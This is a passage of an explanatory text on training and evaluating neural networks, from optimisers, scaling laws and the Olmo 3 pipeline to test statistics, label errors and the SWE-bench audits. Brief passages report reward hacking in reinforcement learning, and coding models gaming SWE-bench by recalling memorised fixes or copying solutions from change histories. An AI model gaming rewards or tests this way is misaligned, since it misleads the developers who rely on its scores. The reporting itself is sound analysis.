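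It is less clear whether Muon saves time. In the same experiments, Muon's own calculations took more than half of the training time, and given equal time, AdamW did better on language and Muon did better on images. These tests used one processor and a basic version of Muon. Muon's calculations take the same time whatever the batch size, so they should take up a smaller share of the time in large runs. *Optimization Benchmark for Diffusion Models on Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports that for diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into data, Muon's final loss was 18% lower than AdamW's after the same number of epochs, but each epoch took 1.45 times as long.

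Estimates of Muon's advantage over AdamW vary more for large language models. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which Muon was about twice as efficient. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers*, which compares 11 optimisers, found much smaller advantages than earlier papers had. It notes that the research behind the twofold claim used a notably low learning rate for AdamW, and it cites another estimate of only 1.1 to 1.2 times. Part of the reported advantage therefore probably came from poor settings for AdamW. Muon's settings need care too. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* tested settings picked at random from a fixed pool, and on average Muon fell 13.7% short of its best result and AdamW 7.5% short of its own. The best learning rate for Muon was about twice AdamW's in the diffusion study but about a third of it in the fine-tuning study, so developers cannot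 simply carry a value over.

### Learning-rate schedules and low precision

Developers change the learning rate during training according to a schedule. It usually rises from zero over the first few thousand steps, a phase called warm-up, because the gradients are large at first and AdamW's averages rest on only a few batches. After the peak it falls, often along a cosine curve:

η_t = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

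where t is the current step and T the last one. With a constant rate, the noise in the gradients would keep knocking the weights around a good solution. Smaller steps let them settle, and the loss falls noticeably as the rate drops.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the learning rate rose for 2,000 steps, to 0.0003 for the 7-billion-weight model and 0.0006 for the 32-billion-weight model. Larger models usually get a lower rate, but this one had batches twice as large, so its gradients were less noisy. The learning-rate schedule makes a partly trained model hard to judge, because the model's loss includes noise that the final steps would remove. To evaluate the larger model during training, the team averaged the weights of four versions saved 1,000 steps apart.

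Training also uses less precise numbers than most scientific computing. Olmo 3 used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that covers about the same range as the usual 32-bit format but has only two to three significant digits. It halves the memory for each number, and modern processors multiply 16-bit numbers much faster. But the next bfloat16 number above 1 is 1.0078, so adding 0.0003 to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Programs therefore commonly keep a 32-bit copy of the weights for the updates and use 16-bit numbers for the multiplications. Eight-bit formats save more memory and time, but their rounding errors are larger. *Delta-Matching* (2026) describes a method for closing the remaining gap in quality and reports tests on a model with 1.67 billion weights, trained on 30 billion tokens, about 0.5% of the text that Olmo 3 used.

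### Choosing size and data together

For each token, the forward pass takes two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. Training a model with N weights on D tokens therefore takes roughly

C ≈ 6ND

operations. With 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, this is 6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²². At the speed that Olmo 3's smaller model reached, 7,700 tokens per second on each graphics processor (GPU), such a run would take about six days on 512 GPUs. The estimate leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which grow with the length of the text. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, N counts only the weights in use.

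The same budget can pay for a large model with little data or a small model with a lot. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many smaller training runs, that predict the loss for each choice. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first influential ones for language models in 2020. They found that the loss was proportional to N^(−0.076) when data were plentiful, so doubling the number of weights cut it by about 5%. They concluded that most of any extra computing should go into larger models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice. They proposed

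L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. They concluded that weights and tokens should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per weight. Their 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size that had used a similar amount of computing.

Besiroglu and colleagues found in 2024 that the published values for this formula did not fit DeepMind's own data. They estimated E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which agree better with the 20-token rule. For the budget of 8.4 × 10²² operations, the rule gives about 26 billion weights and 530 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.04. The 7-billion-weight model with 2 trillion tokens uses the same budget and has a predicted loss of 2.06, so a much smaller model trained on more data does almost as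 well. These values apply only to DeepMind's data and design.

That flatness is why developers now train on far more than 20 tokens per weight. The smaller model is only slightly worse, and it needs about a quarter of the computing for each token it later produces. The larger version of Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per weight, and the smaller one on about 850. The largest of the five small models that Ai2 announced in *Introducing Olmicro* in November 2026 has 2.7 billion weights and was pretrained on about 1,900 tokens per weight.

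Scaling laws also assume a supply of fresh text. Ettinger and colleagues cite research showing that the benefit of training on a document falls rapidly once it has appeared more than a handful of times. The predicted loss may also be a poor guide to success at a particular task, but task scores can follow a trend too. A line fitted to the four smaller Olmicro models predicted the average test score of the largest to within 0.3 points.

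### One run from raw text to base model

Olmicro is the newest family whose data, code and logs Ai2 has published, but it contains only base models, which have had no post-training. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model, released in November 2025, is a more complete example. *Open and Shut*, a newsletter essay, notes that the model's openness is limited because some of its training text came from models with undisclosed training data, such as Qwen.

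Ai2 began with 252.6 billion web documents that Common Crawl had collected from 2013 to 2024. Its filters removed spam, pages that were too short or too long, repetitive text and languages other than English, which left 38.7 billion documents. The length filter removed 40% of the original collection. Deleting exact copies cut the remainder to 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies, such as the same article under different headers, cut it to 9.8 billion. A third pass removed long passages that appeared repeatedly across documents, about 14% of the text.

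The team then sorted the documents into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To choose the proportions, they trained many models with 30 million weights each on different mixtures, fitted a formula that predicted the results from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted results. This raised the share of science and software. Some of the best pages appear up to seven times in the final data, so even one epoch repeats them.

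| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers with their original mathematical notation | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

Pretraining took 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 GPUs and another 35 days on 1,024, including restarts after crashes. The team had planned for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion. At the final speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, 1,024 GPUs would have processed 5.5 trillion tokens in about 32 days, but the run took the equivalent of 40. Crashes account for part of the difference, and slower training earlier in the run may also have contributed.

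The next stage, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens of selected material while the learning rate fell to zero. About 19% was mathematics, 20% code and 14% questions and answers, and other models had written much of the material. The team ran this stage twice, with the data in different orders, and averaged the resulting weights. A final stage of 100 billion tokens extended the text length the model could handle from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. These two stages took about two and a half days.

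### Loss spikes

Hardware failures stop a run, but the optimisation can also go wrong on working hardware. In a loss spike, the loss suddenly rises. It may recover within a few hundred steps or never return to its earlier trend. Unusual batches, high learning rates and numbers too large for their format can all cause a spike.

AdamW's settings affect how much damage an unusual batch does. Suppose a weight's gradient has been 1 for a long time and one batch gives 100. With β₁ = 0.9, m jumps to 10.9. If β₂ is 0.999, √v rises only to 3.3, so the weight moves more than three times as far as usual. If β₂ is 0.95, √v rises to 22.4 and the weight moves about half as far as usual. Many developers use 0.95 for language models.

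The limit on gradient size that protects against exploding gradients also softens spikes. Olmo 3 used a limit of 1.0. If a spike still does lasting harm, developers can go back to a saved version of the weights and skip the batches that came just before the spike.

Some spikes build up over many steps inside attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. Each comparison multiplies a list of numbers called a query by another called a key, and the resulting scores can grow until a few of them dominate. Olmo 3 normalises queries and keys to prevent this. Moonshot AI's researchers had seen scores above 1,000 in a smaller test with Muon. For Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model from 2025 with about a trillion weights, they instead added a rule that shrinks the query and key weights after an update if the largest score in an attention head, one of the parallel units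 that make these comparisons, exceeds 100. A score of 400 is four times the limit, so the rule halves both sets of weights. Moonshot reported that the model then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. This is good evidence that the method works at full scale, though Moonshot did not repeat the full run without the rule.

### From pretraining to post-training

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. If the input is a question, the most probable continuation may be another question, as in an exam paper. Post-training makes the model more likely to answer. Each stage starts from the previous stage's weights but optimises a different objective.

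| Stage | Training material | What the updates increase |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing text | The probability of the next token |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | Requests paired with good answers | The probability of the next token of the answer |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse answers | The probability of the better answer relative to the worse |
| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers, with scores | The average score |

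Fine-tuning means training an existing network further on a smaller, more specific dataset. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general image classifier on its own scans. When developers fine-tune a language model on example answers, they use the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, but usually compute it only on the tokens of the answer, so the model does not learn to write the user's requests.

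In preference tuning, the training data show which of two answers is better. Olmo 3 used direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

L = −ln σ( β(Δ_better − Δ_worse) )

where σ is the sigmoid, β sets the strength of the effect, and Δ is how much the log-probability of an answer has risen since the stage began. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens. It can fall even if both become less probable, as long as the worse one drops further.

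Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a reward. The model writes several answers to a request, and a program scores each one, for instance by checking the result of a calculation or running the code. In a simple version, the loss for an answer is

L = −(r − r̄) ln p(answer)

where r is its reward and r̄ the average reward for the group. This is cross-entropy with the model's own answer in place of the label and a multiplier in front. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The multiplier is 0.75 for a correct answer, which becomes more probable, and −0.25 for a wrong one, which becomes less probable. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the multiplier is zero and the model learns nothing from that request.

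This allows a model to find solutions that nobody wrote down for it. However, a single number rewards the whole answer, which may be thousands of tokens long, including any mistaken steps on the way to a correct result. The model may also earn the reward in ways the developers did not intend, and training can become unstable if the software that generates the answers computes slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the weights.

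Pretraining and post-training are no longer clearly separate. Olmo 3's midtraining data already included example answers and step-by-step reasoning. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes another language model whose pretraining data included text formatted as example answers.

Post-training the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to reason step by step took about nine days. For fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. A full set of preference-tuning runs took only about 18 hours, but cluster faults stretched the work over several days. Reinforcement learning took about five days, of which the team lost at least one to stability problems. The whole process, from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the finished model, took 56 days. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million, at $2 per GPU-hour. This excludes the development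 of the recipe on smaller models. It also excludes a further 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 GPUs, which produced the improved Olmo 3.1 and would have cost about $226,000 at the same price.

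## How do developers decide that a model is accurate enough?

A developer has to choose among many sets of weights, saved at different steps of training and often from separate runs with different learning rates or layer sizes. The training loss is a poor guide to which is best, because a network can lower it by memorising individual examples. The developer also has to estimate how often the chosen version will be right on new inputs, and decide whether that is often enough for the job.

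### Training, validation and test sets

Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three sets before training starts, often 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The program computes gradients only from the training set. Developers use the validation set to make choices such as the learning rate, the number of layers and when to stop training. After making all these choices, they use the test set to estimate the final model's accuracy.

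The network has trained on neither the validation set nor the test set, but the chosen version's validation score still tends to be too high. If a developer tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best validation score, part of its lead is probably luck with those particular examples, and that luck will not carry over to the test set. When examples are scarce, developers may use cross-validation. They split the data into, say, five parts, train five times with a different part held out each time, and average the five scores.

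A network overfits when it learns details of the training examples that do not hold for new ones. For example, a tumour classifier might learn to label a scan "tumour" because it has a scratch in one corner. This lowers the training loss but does not help the network classify other patients' scans. The usual sign of overfitting is that the validation loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling.

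### Early stopping

Early stopping ends training when the validation loss no longer improves. The developer sets the patience, which is the number of checks in a row that may pass without an improvement. After each epoch, or every few thousand steps in a large run, the program does the following:

1. It computes the loss on the validation set.
2. If this is the lowest value so far, it saves the weights and resets a counter to zero.
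3. If not, it adds one to the counter.
4. If the counter has reached the patience, it stops training and restores the saved weights.

Suppose the validation losses over nine epochs are 0.52, 0.41, 0.36, 0.34, 0.35, 0.33, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.35. With a patience of 3, training stops after the ninth epoch and the program restores the weights from the sixth. With a patience of 1, training would have stopped after the fifth epoch and the program would have restored the slightly worse weights from the fourth.

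The best moment to stop training can differ depending on whether developers track validation loss or validation accuracy, because a few confident mistakes can raise the loss while the share of correct answers is still rising. *Don't stop me now* (2026) points out that the chosen measure determines both when training ends and which saved version the developer keeps. On tabular datasets, stopping early generally carried a greater risk of keeping an inferior version than finishing the full run and then choosing among all the versions. The difference was clearest when the program monitored the target measure itself. One likely reason is that a measure such as accuracy moves in jumps and can stay flat for several epochs while the network is still improving.

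Early stopping matters less in the pretraining of language models, which usually goes through most documents only once or a few times. The loss on a fresh batch, before the update, already measures performance on unseen text. Early stopping matters more when fresh text runs out. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) simulated this by limiting training to 200 million tokens, and the loss eventually rose with too many epochs or too many weights. For the largest models relative to the data, the best weight decay was 30 times the usual value. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 cut a fitted measure of overfitting by about 70%, though 0.1 still gave a lower loss when little computing power was available.

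### Double descent

Classical statistics predicts a U-shaped curve, in which test error first falls and then rises as a model becomes more flexible. For squared error, the expected error on a new example is

error = bias² + variance + noise

If developers trained the same design on many different samples of data, bias would be how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance would be how much the predictions differ from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the label that no model could predict. A very small model has high bias because it cannot represent the pattern. A very flexible one can fit the quirks of its training sample, which gives it high variance, so the best size should lie in between.

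Large neural networks don't match this picture well. They can fit even random labels, yet often do better on new examples than smaller networks do. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found both patterns in a single experiment. They trained ResNets of increasing width for 4,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, after giving 15% of the training images a random wrong label. As the networks grew, test error fell, rose to a peak and then fell again.

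The peak came at about the size where a network could only just fit all the training labels, including the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that a network of this size has effectively only one way to fit the data, and that fitting the wrong labels spoils its predictions elsewhere. A much larger network can fit the same data in many ways, and gradient descent tends to find one that fits the wrong labels with little damage to other predictions. The formula above still holds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that variance can rise steeply near the peak and fall again beyond it.

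The same thing can happen during a single training run. With 20% of the labels wrong, small networks improved throughout, medium-sized ones improved and then got worse, as in the classical U-shaped error curve, and large ones improved, got worse, and then improved again. In some runs with 10% of the labels wrong, the final error was lower than at the first minimum, where early stopping would have ended training. Extra data can also hurt a network near the peak. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000 because the larger set moved the peak to their size.

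Wrong labels make double descent much stronger, although Nakkiran and colleagues also found peaks in test error without them, for example on CIFAR-100. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with correct labels showed no double descent. With wrong labels added, its validation accuracy peaked, fell and then only partly recovered, so the best point to stop was the early peak.

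### Grokking

In grokking, a network generalises long after it has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic that uses only the numbers from 0 to 96. The training set contained half of the possible equations. Accuracy on these was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but the network showed hardly any sign of generalising to the other half until about 100,000 steps, and validation accuracy took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The validation loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling again, so early stopping with any ordinary patience would have kept a network that barely generalised.

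The delay depended heavily on the amount of training data. On another task, with 25% to 30% of the equations in the training set, removing one percentage point made the median wait 40% to 50% longer. With larger training sets, the training and validation curves stayed much closer together. Weight decay helped more than anything else the researchers tried, and it required less than half as much data as most other methods. For some operations, the networks never generalised within the allotted steps, so a long wait does not guarantee success.

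### What this changes about when to stop

In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) argue that neither double descent nor grokking is much of a concern in practice. Double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size, and ordinary regularisation (measures against overfitting, such as weight decay and early stopping) should remove it. They report that grokking occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets, and that attempts to produce it in realistic settings had failed.

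Work on language models has since complicated the second claim. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports "local" grokking, in which performance on other tasks keeps improving after the training loss has levelled off. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) took pairs of sentences that test a point of grammar and separated those whose key phrase had appeared in a stretch of the pretraining text from those whose phrase had not. For all five points of grammar, generalisation to the second group came late. These delays are milder than the one in modular division, but they mean that a model's skills can still be developing when its loss curve is flat.

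Nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a second improvement is coming. *ILDR* (2026) describes a signal, computed from the network's internal values, that detects the start of grokking early. Stopping soon after the signal appeared shortened training by 18.6% on average, but validation accuracy at that point varied widely between runs with different random starting values. The tests covered only algorithmic tasks.

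Early stopping therefore remains a sensible default, especially when labels are noisy and the network is only just large enough to fit them. If the computing budget allows, the developer can continue one run well past the first minimum in the loss. This uses only computing time, as long as the program saves the best weights. If the loss does not fall again, stronger weight decay or a larger network may help more than training longer.

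### How much a test score can bear

A test score is an estimate from a sample, like the result of an opinion poll. If a model is right on a share p of n independent test examples, the 95% interval around its accuracy is roughly

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model scores 95% on 1,000 test examples, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 95% ± 1.4 percentage points. With 10,000 examples, the margin shrinks to ± 0.4 points. Intervals calculated this way contain the true accuracy about 95 times in 100, provided that the test examples come from the same distribution as the cases the model handles in use.

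The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. If the 1,000 scans come from 100 patients with ten scans each, and the model gets either all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong, the test effectively has only 100 examples, and the interval widens to ± 4.3 points.

When two models are tested on the same examples, the margin of error on the difference between their scores depends on how many examples only one of them gets right. Suppose model A gets 950 out of 1,000 right and model B gets 958. If B is right on 20 that A gets wrong, and A is right on 12 that B gets wrong, the difference is 0.8 ± 1.1 points, so B may be no better. If those counts are 10 and 2 instead, the difference is 0.8 ± 0.7 points, so B is probably better.

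Using a test set repeatedly turns it into another validation set. If 100 models all had a true accuracy of 95%, and their errors on a test of 1,000 examples were independent, the best would score about 96.7% on average by luck alone. Real models tend to fail on the same examples, which makes the effect smaller.

Studies have found that reusing a test set does less damage than feared. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures. Researchers had used the old sets to compare models for years. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but models that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, and their lead tended to grow. If the later gains had come mainly from a chance fit to the old test images, they should have shrunk on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded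 that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder. Also in 2019, Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, in which entrants see their scores on one part of the test data and the organisers rank them on another. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the first part. Repeated use therefore seems to affect the ranking of models less than their scores, at least when test sets are large.

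### Precision, recall and the decision threshold

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but users seldom do. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 have a disease. A program that clears everyone is 98% accurate and finds no one. Two other measures separate the kinds of error:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

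Precision is the share of flagged people who have the disease. Recall is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Both depend on the decision threshold, the probability above which the model flags a person. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision.

In this invented example, a missed case costs 20 times as much as a false alarm:

| Threshold | Missed cases | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Total cost |
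|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | – | 0% | 4,000 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 50 | 98.7% | 71% | 60% | 1,650 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 150 | 98.1% | 52% | 80% | 950 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 400 | 95.8% | 32% | 92% | 720 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 1,000 | 90.0% | 16% | 98% | 1,080 |

A threshold of 0.05 has the lowest cost here, although it is less accurate than flagging nobody. A calculation gives almost the same threshold. For a person with probability p of having the disease, clearing them has an expected cost of 20p and flagging them has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging has the lower expected cost when 20p > 1 − p, which means p > 1/21, or about 0.048. This calculation works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. The developer should choose the threshold on the validation set, because choosing it on the test set would make the model look better than it is.

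The factor of 20 is a judgment that someone has to make by weighing a late diagnosis against an unnecessary biopsy and the staff time it takes. A clinic with few specialists may reasonably choose a higher threshold than a large hospital. Precision also depends on how common the disease is, so it can fall sharply where cases are rarer.

### Results by subgroup

A model can have high average accuracy and still do badly on one group. Pandey (2026), who works on deployed systems, gives the example in *Your ML model passed every test* of a model with 94% accuracy overall but 61% on the customers who bring in the most revenue. If those customers made up a tenth of all cases, the model would be right on 97.7% of the rest. Pandey recommends holding back a release if accuracy falls for an important group, even when the average holds steady.

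In the 2018 study *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The highest error rate of any program was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Breaking down the results by group makes each sample smaller. A group with 50 test examples and 80% accuracy has a margin of error of about ±11 points, so a modest gap between groups may be due to chance, and developers can miss a serious one. Developers who compare dozens of groups should also expect some to look bad by chance. The best remedy is to decide beforehand which groups matter and collect enough examples of each. For a medical classifier, the groups might be defined by age, sex, skin colour, hospital and type of scanner, with recall reported separately for each group.

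### Errors in the labels

A test can mark a correct answer wrong because the label used to check it is wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong in the test sets of ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. For ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, the estimate is about 6%. An algorithm flagged examples on which a trained model's predictions conflicted with the label, and five people then reviewed each flagged example, or each of a sample of them for the two largest datasets.

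Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of the models, but the larger models were more likely to reproduce the wrong labels, apparently because they had learned systematic mistakes that the training and test sets shared. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on ImageNet with corrected labels, the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled examples rose by 6%. A company whose data are messier than ImageNet could therefore pick the wrong model by trusting its test labels.

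That study checked only the examples its algorithm had flagged, so it gave a lower bound. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel the whole ImageNet validation set. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Under the new labels, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventional classifiers and by 5% to 6% for language models that accept images. Part of this gain comes from a more lenient scoring rule, which counts a model as right if it names any of the labelled objects in an image.

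Wrong labels are especially common among the examples that models find hardest. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet and collected the 1,892 images that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. These errors are a problem for developers who make a harder test by keeping only the examples that current models fail. In one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Correcting the labels had only a modest effect on the results, changing the best model's accuracy by about one point and moving the leading models by at most two places in the ranking.

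Benchmarks for language models have the same problem. *Jais 3* (2026) cites an estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, contain errors, and notes that wrong answer keys in an Arabic counterpart limit the achievable score to about 96%. Near such a ceiling, differences between models' scores may be due more to errors in the answer key than to the models' abilities. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describes an automatic way to find suspect questions. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others.

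### Leakage and contamination

Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the training process. Pandey lists the common routes. The same example, or a near-copy, may be in both the training and test sets. The training data may include events from after the test period, which would not be available to a deployed model. Developers may also prepare the data before splitting it, for example by picking the twenty measurements that best predict the label across the whole dataset. The test labels then influence the model. With enough measurements to choose from, this can produce high test accuracy even when the labels are random.

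Shuffling the data does not prevent leakage between the training and test sets. For medical scans, the developer should put all of a patient's images in the same set, and for forecasts, the test period should come after the training period. Kapoor and Narayanan reported in 2023 that researchers had found leakage affecting 294 papers across 17 scientific fields.

Contamination is the leakage of test questions or answers into a language model's training text. It is hard to avoid because developers collect training data from the web, which contains benchmarks and discussions of their answers. A contaminated model can repeat a memorised answer without being able to solve a similar new problem.

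### The SWE-bench audits

SWE-bench tests whether a language model can fix real software. Each task gives the model a problem report from an open-source Python project and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests then check the model's changes. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The best reported score on this subset rose from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months and was levelling off. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) then presented an audit of the remaining failures.

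The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were not in the task description. For instance, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution failed if it gave the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

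About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%, so a score of 80.9% left little room for legitimate improvement. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description omitted, and the software version that had introduced it.

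OpenAI tested for contamination directly by having GPT-5 question three companies' models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given little more than the task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had trained on some of the material, but it does not show how much this raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

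That recommendation did not last. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. Automated checks with a final human judgement found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate review by engineers found 34.1%. Leading models' scores on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above 73% on the lower count or 66% on the higher one, so models must have passed many broken tasks. Some had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Copying may also have contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models took solutions from the projects' change histories.

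The flaws therefore push scores both up and down, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for them. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. Keeping new tasks private would also reduce contamination, but it would make it harder for outsiders to check the tests for errors.

### Setting a release threshold

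A useful release threshold specifies the measure, the cases and the minimum value, and the developer sets it before seeing the results. An early medical example is IDx-DR, software that uses neural networks to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. In its main trial, published by Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, the goals were 85% for recall, which doctors call sensitivity, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears. In 819 patients from ten primary-care sites, the software achieved 87.2% recall and 90.7% specificity. The 95% confidence interval for recall ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true value could have been below the goal.

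The US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. The agency's standard for this type of device requires clinical tests of sensitivity, specificity and precision but sets no minimum for any of them. The manufacturer has to propose figures and justify them for the intended patients.

A general language model has no equivalent figure, because people use it for thousands of different tasks. Developers compare a new model with the previous one on many benchmarks, and some of their most explicit release thresholds concern dangerous abilities, where a high score leads to stricter conditions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants who used the model scored about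 2.5 times as high on plans for acquiring a biological weapon as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

With thresholds of this kind, the dangerous error is to underestimate a model's capability, which happens when a test rejects correct solutions. OpenAI uses coding results in its deployment and safety decisions, so it had reason to audit the tests as well as the models.

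## What happens when the trained model receives a new input?

A deployed model runs only the forward pass. The software around it prepares the input and turns the network's scores into an answer or an action.

### One photograph through a classifier

Suppose a clinic uses a network to look for disease in photographs of the retina. The network takes 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, so the program first shrinks the camera's picture to that size. It then rescales the colour values. Vulkan's *Inference Explained*, a tutorial on running networks on graphics processors, gives the usual rule for networks trained on ImageNet, which is to divide each value by 255, subtract the training data's average for that colour, and divide by the standard deviation for that colour. For red, the average is 0.485 and the standard deviation 0.229, so a red value of 200 becomes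 (0.784 − 0.485)/0.229 = 1.31. These steps have to match the ones the developers used in training.

The model then runs the forward pass. In the tutorial's example, the first layer slides 64 small filters across the picture. Each filter has 147 weights (7 × 7 pixels × 3 colours) and moves two pixels at a time, producing 112 × 112 outputs. In total, this layer computes 802,816 numbers, which takes about 118 million multiplications. Dozens of further layers reduce the picture to a list of perhaps 2,048 features, from which the output layer computes a score for each category.

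If the scores are 0.4 for disease and 2.6 for no disease, softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90. If a missed case is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier screening example, the threshold for disease is about 0.05, so the software refers the patient to a specialist. With a threshold of 0.5, the same network and photograph would not have led to a referral.

### Training mode and evaluation mode

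Dropout and batch normalisation work differently during training and inference, so software libraries let developers switch a network between training and evaluation modes.

Dropout is meant to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets a random share of a layer's outputs to zero, which discourages the network from relying on any single unit. It divides the remaining outputs by the share it keeps on average, so that the average total stays the same. Suppose three hidden units have outputs of 2, 4 and 6, the next unit adds them up, and dropout removes each with probability 0.5. Depending on which units remain, the total is 0, 4, 8, 12, 12, 16, 20 or 24, with an average of 12. In evaluation mode, all three units stay on without rescaling, so the total is always 12.

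In training mode, batch normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation of the current batch and stores running averages of both. In evaluation mode, it uses the stored averages for every input. If the stored mean is 10 and the stored standard deviation is 2, a value of 14 becomes (14 − 10)/2 = 2. In training mode, the same 14 in a batch with 16 and 18 becomes −1.22, because the batch has a mean of 16 and a standard deviation of 1.63.

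If a developer leaves the clinic's network in training mode, dropout can therefore give the same photograph a different probability each time, and batch normalisation makes one patient's result depend on the other photographs in the batch. A batch of one is worse, because in a fully connected layer each value is its own mean, so the normalised result is zero whatever the photograph shows. Each request also changes the stored averages, so the network's behaviour can drift even though its weights stay fixed. The opposite mistake, training in evaluation mode, turns off dropout, which protects against overfitting, and normalises with stored averages that are not updated as the weights change.

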